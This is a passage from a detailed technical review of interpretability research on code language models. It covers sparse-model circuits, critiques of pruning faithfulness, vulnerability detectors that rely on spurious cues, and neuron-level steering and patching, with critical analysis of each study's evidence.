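The bracket circuit is also less complete than the string circuit. The drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that the researchers considered redundant. They removed these by hand and rescaled two other nodes to compensate. They also tested whether the removed parts were redundant. For example, they replaced one channel's layer 3 activation with a linear function of its layer 2 activation, which did less than a fifth of the damage of setting it to zero. Still, they acknowledge that careless rescaling can hide superposition.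 The six main channels have 283 edges, so finding this circuit without the task would probably be difficult.

The third circuit tracks a variable's type. After `current = set()`, the model should later continue `current` with `.add`, and after `current = ""` it should continue with `+=`. Gao and colleagues believe that the model does this in two steps. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` into the vector of the token `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the earlier token that carries the same name, `set()` or `""`, and copies the type from it.

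No MLP neuron in this description represents "`current` is a set". Attention channels carry the type between positions, so a search restricted to MLP neurons would miss most of the route. The explanation is also partial, and its seven named channels have 100 edges in total.

### Sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues interpreted these three circuits by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. Their main evidence for sparse training comes from all 20 tasks. They compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary Python code, and pruned both to the same task loss. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

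They also found that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task. A circuit could still do the task when they fixed every other node at its average, and performance dropped severely when they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from counting edges. If a dense circuit has 10 neurons that each read from the same 10 channels, it has 100 edges between them. A sparse circuit with the same number of neurons and channels might have only 10, because most weights throughout the model are zero. Its route would be easier to follow, but the computation would still involve as many neurons and channels.

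Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in vision transformers. After pruning, the circuit for each class's decision contained far fewer weights but no fewer nodes, and classes shared nodes as much as before. Zhang removed weights from trained image models, whereas Gao and colleagues enforced sparsity during most of training, so the result may not carry over. Zhang's finding is still a good reason to report nodes as well as edges.

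The circuits also fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Under this standard, if a researcher claims that two activations of a node mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect the task. If the researcher claims that a node is irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect the task either. Fixing a node at its average tests only one value. The circuits met the swapping requirement for some tasks but not others. In the bracket circuit, for example, a channel's strength distinguishes positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one, so "active" and "inactive" don't describe it fully.

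They also give a reason for not relying on swaps between paired prompts, the method Huang and colleagues used to test for mediation. In one version of the type task, the variable's name differs between pairs but is the same within each pair. Swapping activations within a pair therefore can't reveal the components that copy the name, even though the model needs them. A swapping test can show that a neuron carries a feature, but it can miss parts of the route that handle what the two programs share.

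### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a critique, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and extracted circuits for three tasks:

- In the pronoun task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
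- In the object task, the model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her".
- In the question task, the model chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

The main result partly held up. On the pronoun and object tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the sparse models' missing weights alone don't explain the difference. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

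Drori then tested whether the pruned circuits behaved like the original models. One test used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. As with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, this result weakens the evidence from pruning's success on the real task. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, however, so the method did distinguish between the two tasks to some extent.

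In one pronoun circuit, pruning had removed an important attention pattern. The original head attended strongly to the name, while the pruned head attended equally to every token. The pruned head still copied the right information because its remaining value channels were active almost only on names. An engineer who studied only the pruned circuit would misunderstand how the original model finds the name.

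Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. In one object circuit, a node in layer 0 was negative on female names, but in the original model it was positive on male names. In a question circuit, a node separated questions from statements only after pruning. Such changes are a particular problem for neuron-level tracing, because a label that is accurate for the pruned model would be wrong for the original model.

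Finally, Drori checked how the circuits behaved on slightly different inputs. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people in the object task always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first person or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts. 77 runs reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits used the opposite-gender rule.

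One possible cause is the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most of what the layers write to the stream, so normalisation magnifies whatever remains. A node with a tiny effect in the full model can then determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the original model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the scaling does not fully solve the problem.

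### How much of the critique applies to the code circuits?

Drori's setup differs from Gao and colleagues' in ways that could matter. Drori used smaller models that worked on English, and set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they gave circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. An unnamed researcher who had run similar experiments replied to the post with surprise, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The researcher also said the evidence that nodes change their roles was very clear.

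The hand-checked code circuits have support that doesn't depend on pruning. The long-list errors occurred in the unpruned model, and one node in the string circuit kept its meaning on ordinary training text. The sixteenfold result has less support of this kind, because it averages over pruned circuits that nobody examined in the same detail. The necessity test shows only that the original model needs a node for the task, and the node may do a different job there than in the pruned circuit. Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault rather than sparse training, and that the size comparison should be repeated with a more faithful method.

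In another reply, someone who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler parts suggests how that might be done. In a large network, a pruning method can pick deletions whose effects cancel out. For example, a circuit might keep a node that adds 3 points to the correct answer while deleting another that subtracts 3. The circuit looks accurate, but in the full model the two nodes together contribute nothing. The commenter proposes using an adversary to choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete. It would restore the node that subtracts 3, and the circuit would fail.

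The adversary also needs limits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that under superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise, most of which normally cancels out. If 1,000 of them each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 0.3 in size. An adversary that could delete all the positive ones would leave a total of about −5, which would break a circuit even if it were faithful. One suggested fix is to make the adversary choose once for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit the noise on each input separately.

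The same reply suggests that similar cancellation may affect recent work on neurons, but its writer had not checked. Arora and colleagues traced circuits in ordinary language models, choosing neurons by their attribution scores. They did not train switches to minimise the task loss, which should make lucky combinations of neurons less likely, although they too tested circuits by fixing all neurons outside the circuit at their averages.

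### Explaining one weight at a time

A pruned circuit describes how a model handles a single task with most of its parts removed. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided both limitations by removing one weight at a time and checking the effect on a broad sample of text. They studied the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

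For each weight, they found the tokens where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to predict where the weight matters. For one weight in the Python model, the function checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

To test a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f is true, and calculated the recovery:

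r = 1 − (loss with f − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They calculated v the same way, but restored the weight only where f is *false*. The score is the smaller of r and 1 − v. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only on `import` and `from` reduces the rise to 0.00004, r is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.00038, v is 0.05. The score is then 0.9, above their threshold of 0.75. They rejected any function that was true for more than half of the tokens, so a function that picked tokens at random would score at most about 0.5.

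On text that the language model had not seen, 12–31% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had a description that passed. Under a stricter test, which required the score to be reliably above a baseline across different samples of text, the rates were 15% for the Python model and 9.6% for Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for the dense models.

The exact percentages depend on the method. Changing the language model shifted them by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave higher rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The later title uses the weaker "appear" instead of "are".

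The study also shows how much a neuron's label can leave out. Neuron 1863 in the Python model mostly activates on numbers, so it looks like a "number neuron". But the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits, along with some more general cases. Sharma and colleagues also named a number neuron in UniXCoder, and its top tokens were mostly three-digit numbers. It might have a similar structure, but UniXCoder's dense weights would make this difficult to check.

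Context matters even more for strings. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. When the function could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When it could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A weight that depends on an opening quote 50 tokens earlier would still count as uninterpretable, so the rates may be too low.

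These descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also removed weights one at a time, which can hide a weight's importance if another weight can compensate for its removal. Their results therefore give many local pieces of routes that hold across ordinary text, whereas Gao and colleagues traced a few whole routes for particular tasks.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

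Programmers don't use weight-sparse models and probably won't. Gao and colleagues estimate that such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, but don't expect to train the most capable models this way.

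They therefore tried training a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing four-layer dense model. Before each attention or MLP part, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. The training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions.

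The researchers could then change one channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one:

change = s · (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the channel's activation on the actual prompt, a′ is its activation on a matching prompt with the other feature, g is the channel's row in the bridge, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. For the string task, a came from a prompt with a double quote and a′ from one with a single quote. Adding the change to the dense model's activations sharply increased the probability that the model would close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

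Another experiment used a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. Changing this channel on the line `return True` made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

A bridge maps a feature to a direction in the dense model's residual stream, not to a neuron. The feature has its own channel in the sparse model, but the row g has a value for every coordinate of the dense residual stream. The experiment tests whether that direction affects the output. It doesn't establish that the dense model computes the quote type with the same few neurons and attention head as the sparse model.

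Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models with different random starts. But models can make the same errors for different reasons. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares the computation more directly, using GPT-2 before and after extra training that made its attention sparse. The important attention connections in the two versions overlapped only partly, though reliably more than chance. The extra training had partly reorganised the computation, so the original model did not necessarily use the routes found in the sparse version.

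## Can neuron-level traces expose or correct reliance on the wrong signal?

Sharma and colleagues wanted to trace neurons partly for security reasons. Engineers often train models for specialised tasks on synthetic code because labelling real code by hand takes a long time. A vulnerability detector can then learn an accidental pattern in the examples, such as a buffer named `buf`, instead of the vulnerability itself. A trace from the name to the detector's output would expose the mistake, and might let an engineer correct it by changing a few neurons.

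### Names, delimiters and formatting

There is good evidence that detectors make this kind of mistake. *UntrustVul* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers examined explanations of detectors' verdicts by hand and reported that the models often relied on identifiers, keywords and delimiters that were frequent in the training data, rather than on the cause of the vulnerability. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) adds formatting tokens to the list and warns that such features can be especially harmful to detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens.

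Researchers learned this without neuron tracing, and engineers can remove some of these signals without it too. The detectors ReVeal and DeepWukong replace names with symbols such as `VAR1` and `FUN1` before the model processes the code, so the model can't rely on a name like `buf`. Renaming doesn't help when the misleading pattern is a whole statement or a dependency between statements, but *UntrustVul* presents an automatic method for flagging untrustworthy verdicts at those levels too.

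Better test data can also expose the problem. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) cites the example of StarCoder2, a code model whose F1 score was 68.26% on an older benchmark but only 3.09% on PrimeVul, which has more accurate labels. Older datasets contain many duplicates and wrong labels, so a high score on them may be weak evidence that a model recognises vulnerabilities. A low score on better data shows that something is wrong, but not which signal the model relied on.

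### Twenty neurons in a vulnerability detector

Al Atiiq and colleagues looked for the signal inside Gemma-2-2b, a general language model with 26 layers. They had it classify 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, without any further training. For each neuron in four of the layers, they calculated

S = average activation on vulnerable functions − average activation on safe functions

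They then set the 20 highest-scoring neurons in layer 7 to zero and tested the model on functions it had originally classified correctly. It now recognised only 50.6% of the vulnerable functions, but still recognised 94.1% of the safe ones. (They describe the units as MLP neurons. Their software can replace each MLP with a transcoder, a learned approximation, so the units may in fact be dictionary features.)

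This comes closer to the original goal than matching neurons to strings or numbers, because it concerns a detector's own predictions. But the results table has no control in which 20 random neurons are set to zero, and the model may have been easy to push towards "safe". The percentages are consistent with 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If these were all the functions the model had classified correctly, it originally found only 35% of the vulnerabilities and labelled most functions "safe". Almost any change that made "safe" slightly more likely would then lower its score on vulnerable code and barely affect its score on safe code.

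The 20 neurons may also respond to a function's length. At each layer, the researchers counted 25,000–220,000 active units for vulnerable functions and 5,000–15,000 for safe ones. No layer of this model has that many units per token, so the counts must be totals over many tokens. The vulnerable functions were therefore probably longer, and the researchers don't mention matching the two groups by length.

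Length could even explain their main claim, that the model relies on "safety detectors". These are attention heads that supposedly recognise safe patterns such as bounds checks, so that the model calls code vulnerable when they find nothing. The researchers identified them with the score

I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 · (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

where m is the head's average highest attention weight and H is the entropy of its attention, which is higher when attention is more spread out. A negative score marks a safety detector. Suppose a head ignores the code's content and attends equally to every token. With 400 tokens in the vulnerable functions and 100 in the safe ones, m is 0.0025 and 0.01, and H is 5.99 and 4.61. The score is −0.70, so this head would look like a stronger safety detector than any that the researchers found, since their top head scored −0.49.

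The ablations also conflict with the claim that the model calls code vulnerable when it finds no safe patterns. If that were true, switching off a safety detector should make safe code look vulnerable. When the researchers switched off one of their top five safety detectors, a head in layer 0, the model called 38.5% of the vulnerable functions safe, but only 4.9% of the safe functions vulnerable.

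Pairs of vulnerable functions and their corrected versions would be a better test, because the two are usually similar in length. Al Atiiq and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could fool the model by adding irrelevant bounds checks to vulnerable code. They did not try this, but it would test their theory with little effort and without access to neurons.

### Predicting whether a program will be correct

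An engineer who can't identify the wrong signal might still want a warning that the model is about to make a mistake. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such a warning in Gemma-2-2b. Each prompt contained the description and three tests for a problem from MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three tests.

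They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model started writing, and used existing sparse autoencoders to convert it into dictionary features. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text. To find features that predict wrong programs, they used the t-statistic, which compares the difference between two averages with how much the values vary:

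t = (μ_wrong − μ_right) / √(σ²_wrong/N_wrong + σ²_right/N_right)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a feature's nonzero activations, and N is the number of programs. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for predicting right programs. The researchers searched all 26 layers on half of the problems, then used a tenth to set thresholds and the rest for testing. The best predictor of wrong programs was in layer 19, and the best predictor of right ones in layer 16.

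They report that the first feature detects errors reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821, while the second does poorly, with 0.504. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so most of its programs were wrong anyway. The last column gives the score for simply flagging every program:

| Feature predicts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every program is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong program | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
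| right program | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The supposedly reliable alarm does no better than flagging every program as wrong, but the other feature does better. A fairer measure here is AUROC, the probability that a random wrong program gets a higher score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and both features scored about 0.6, so they carry only a little information about whether a program is correct.

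Tahimic and Cheng also found that the alarm's F1 score rose to 0.986 when they made the model choose its tokens more randomly, and they took this as a sign of robustness. But more random choices usually produce more failed programs, and if 97% of the programs were wrong, an alarm that flagged every program would get about the same score.

For MBPP, running the three tests gives an engineer a much better alarm. When there are no tests, the natural alternative is an ordinary probe on the model's activations, but Tahimic and Cheng do not compare their features with one. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) suggests that this comparison would be worthwhile. In its experiments, three sizes of a code model were only 51%, 49% and 40% accurate when asked whether a program was vulnerable, while linear probes on the models' internal vectors could detect vulnerable code. The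 probes used whole vectors and did not assign a meaning to any neuron or dictionary feature.

### Are the features in a bug detector interpretable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) used paired data of the kind that Al Atiiq and colleagues lacked. For each bug, the data included the faulty Java function and its corrected version. Defects4J supplied 488 bugs and GitBug-Java 90, all from real projects. A third set had 162 artificial bugs in solutions to HumanEval problems.

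They ran every function through two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and converted the activations at each layer into dictionary features. They ranked each feature j by

Δⱼ = average of |cⱼ(faulty) − cⱼ(corrected)|

where cⱼ is the feature's activation. The top features became the inputs to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The language models themselves needed no further training.

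Because the formula uses absolute values, it finds features that change when a programmer edits the code, whether or not they indicate a bug. Suppose one feature rises by 2 in half of the faulty functions and falls by 2 in the other half. It scores 2, even though the direction of its change can't be used to tell which version is faulty. A feature that is always higher by 1 in the faulty version scores only 1, although it is a much better bug detector.

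The baselines included nearest-neighbour and random forest classifiers based on TF-IDF, which represents a function by how often each token occurs and how rare it is elsewhere. The researchers also trained GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT, a recent text encoder, to recognise the bugs. The best classifiers built on dictionary features beat all of these:

| Data | Bugs | Model that supplied the features | F1 |
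|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 |
| HumanEval | 162 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 |

Half of the functions in each set are faulty, so calling every function faulty would score 0.67. The HumanEval result is no higher. The GitBug-Java result is much higher, but the test set had only about 36 functions, a fifth of the data, so each function is worth nearly three percentage points. The researchers also compared many combinations of layer and number of features, but describe only a training set and a test set. If they chose the best combination by its test score, that score is probably too high.

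The fine-tuned encoders were also weak baselines on this set. The larger ModernBERT has about 345 million parameters but was fine-tuned on only about 144 functions. A linear probe on the original activations would have shown whether the sparse autoencoder added anything, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Melo and colleagues mostly used the features as inputs to the classifier and illustrated only two. The first, in GPT-2 Small, was active where a function joined pieces of text into a database address. The faulty version of the function added a slash even when no database name followed. The second, in layer 0 of Gemma 2B, was active on the tokens of a condition that chose between two kinds of quotation mark. Both examples show features responding near a bug, but the corrected address function also joins pieces of text, so activity there doesn't distinguish the faulty version from the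 corrected one.

The researchers acknowledge that the features may reflect superficial patterns, citing evidence that sparse autoencoders can produce apparently interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. To test whether a feature detects the bug, they could change unrelated details of the faulty code and check that the feature stays active, then fix only the bug and check that it switches off.

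### Steering the model towards correct programs

Finding a warning signal is easier than correcting the model. For steering, Tahimic and Cheng wanted features that act like switches, so they chose them by a different score:

separation = share of right programs where the feature is active − share of wrong programs where it is active

The best feature, in layer 16, had a separation of 0.221. The researchers multiplied its direction by 29, a strength they had chosen because it corrected the most programs, and added the result to the residual stream. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones.

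These percentages correspond to 11 of 272 wrong programs corrected and 17 of 116 correct programs broken, so steering reduced the number of correct programs from 116 to 110. Some corrections were substantial. In one, the original function set every letter's count to zero, and the steered model wrote a loop that counted the letters correctly.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the alarm predicts an error, which would protect correct programs. But at its reported precision and recall, the alarm would flag about 268 of the 272 incorrect programs and about 113 of the 116 correct ones, leaving only about three correct programs unsteered. A stricter threshold would protect more correct programs, but with an AUROC of about 0.6, the alarm would also miss many errors.

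The researchers also changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write the steering direction to the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the programs the model had previously got right, compared with 19.0% for a control feature from layer 1. The direction clearly matters, but perhaps because it helps the model start writing code rather than because it represents correctness. After the change, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The tokens that the direction promotes most, such as spaces, tabs and comment marks, also fit this explanation.

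### Retraining the neurons for one language

Fine-tuning on more code is the usual way to improve a model's output. Its main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one language makes the model worse at others. Yin and colleagues tested whether their programming-language neurons could make fine-tuning more precise. They compared their method with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them.

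Training Llama-3.1-8B on Python with a neuron-guided method raised its Python pass@3 score on the MCEval benchmark from 36% to 46%, while training it with LoRA raised the score to 42%. Its Go score fell by 20.8% with the neuron-guided method and by 29.2% with LoRA.

These differences are small. All the scores are even percentages, which suggests 50 problems per language. If so, neuron-guided training solved 23 Python problems and LoRA solved 21, and the gap in Go was also two problems. LoRA did better when the target was JavaScript, scoring 52% against 44%. The results on forgetting are more persuasive because they cover more comparisons. Averaged over training runs for all five languages, scores in the other languages fell by 2.6% with the neuron-guided method and 7.0% with LoRA.

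Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the chosen neurons matter. Yin and colleagues describe unfreezing every module that contains a chosen neuron, such as a large MLP matrix. Such a matrix holds weights for 14,336 neurons, so training it also changes thousands of neurons they didn't choose.

The reported numbers make it unclear whether they did this. One such matrix has about 59 million weights, or 0.73% of the model, but they say that training changed only 0.48% of the model for Python and 0.03% for Go. Training two vectors of 4,096 weights for each chosen neuron would change close to these shares, so they may have updated individual neurons instead.

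In either case, the experiments lack a control that applies the same training to randomly chosen neurons or modules. The method changed fewer weights than LoRA, which changed 0.53% of the weights, and a smaller update might cause less forgetting whichever weights it changes. An even easier comparison would be LoRA with fewer trainable weights, or a training set that mixes some Go into the Python.

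### Patching one neuron at a time

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, tried a more direct correction. Their method, MINT (earlier called MENT), repairs a code generator by changing one or two MLP neurons whenever it predicts the wrong next token. In one example, a model wrote `distance.manhattan()`, which doesn't exist in the SciPy library, instead of `distance.cityblock()`. The repair has three steps:

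1. Use activations and gradients to find the ten neurons that contributed most to the wrong token.
2. Calculate a change to each neuron's weights that should favour the right token.
3. Simulate the changes and apply the most helpful one, repeating if necessary with up to five neurons.

The new weights are

r′ = (r + αs) / (1 + α)

where r is the neuron's old weight vector and s is a direction from the wrong token towards the right one. If r is (1, 0), s is (0, 1) and α is 1, the new vector is (0.5, 0.5). A larger α turns it further towards s, and the method uses the smallest α that makes the right token as probable as possible.

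The repairs raised StarCoder2-3B's share of correct tokens on a set of shell commands from 61.9% to 86.1%. An older method, which doubles the activations of selected neurons, reached 65.3%. But Gu and colleagues tested each repair on the same prompt they had used to make it, so these figures measure whether a patch took effect without testing whether the model learned anything more general.

They also built a benchmark of 450 items to measure effects on other prompts. Each item starts from an ordinary use of a token, such as `=` in an assignment, and a patch makes the model produce a different token, such as `+`. Related prompts use the same original token, and unrelated prompts use others. The table gives the changes in accuracy, which here seems to mean the share of prompts where the new token takes over:

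| Model | Related prompts | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 0.675 | 0.156 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.476 | 0.058 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.273 | 0.053 |

Affecting 5–16% of unrelated prompts is a large side effect for a patch meant to correct one token. The changes on related prompts are hard to count as a benefit, because replacing `=` with `+` in every assignment would break most programs. The benchmark measures how widely a patch affects other prompts, but a good repair should affect only those where the new token is correct.

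Gu and colleagues also tried choosing the ten candidate neurons at random. The repair still consistently corrected the output for the target prompt, but had almost no effect on related prompts. Correcting a single output is therefore poor evidence that the patched neuron caused the error. The method is designed to find neurons that can solve a failure, which Gu and colleagues distinguish from the neurons that produced it.

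Repairs can also interfere with one another. In one shell command, the method corrected all four wrong tokens, but the repaired model then wrote an underscore in a file path where it had previously written a slash.

Other methods for editing code models have similar problems, even when they don't work on single neurons. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) found that no existing technique did well at making the edit, extending it to related prompts and leaving other behaviour alone. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), four methods that rewrite weights (ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MALMEN) made three code models noticeably worse at unrelated problems. FT-L, a restricted form of fine-tuning, left performance on those problems close to its original level. So did GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate lookup table, and a variant of it. In the 2024 benchmark, however,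 FT-L considerably damaged one model's other abilities.

None of these repairs targeted a vulnerability detector that relies on names. To check such a repair, an engineer would need programs with and without the flaw, each in several versions with different names. The engineer could also use these programs to retrain the detector so that names no longer predict the label, which makes retraining the obvious baseline for any neuron-level correction.
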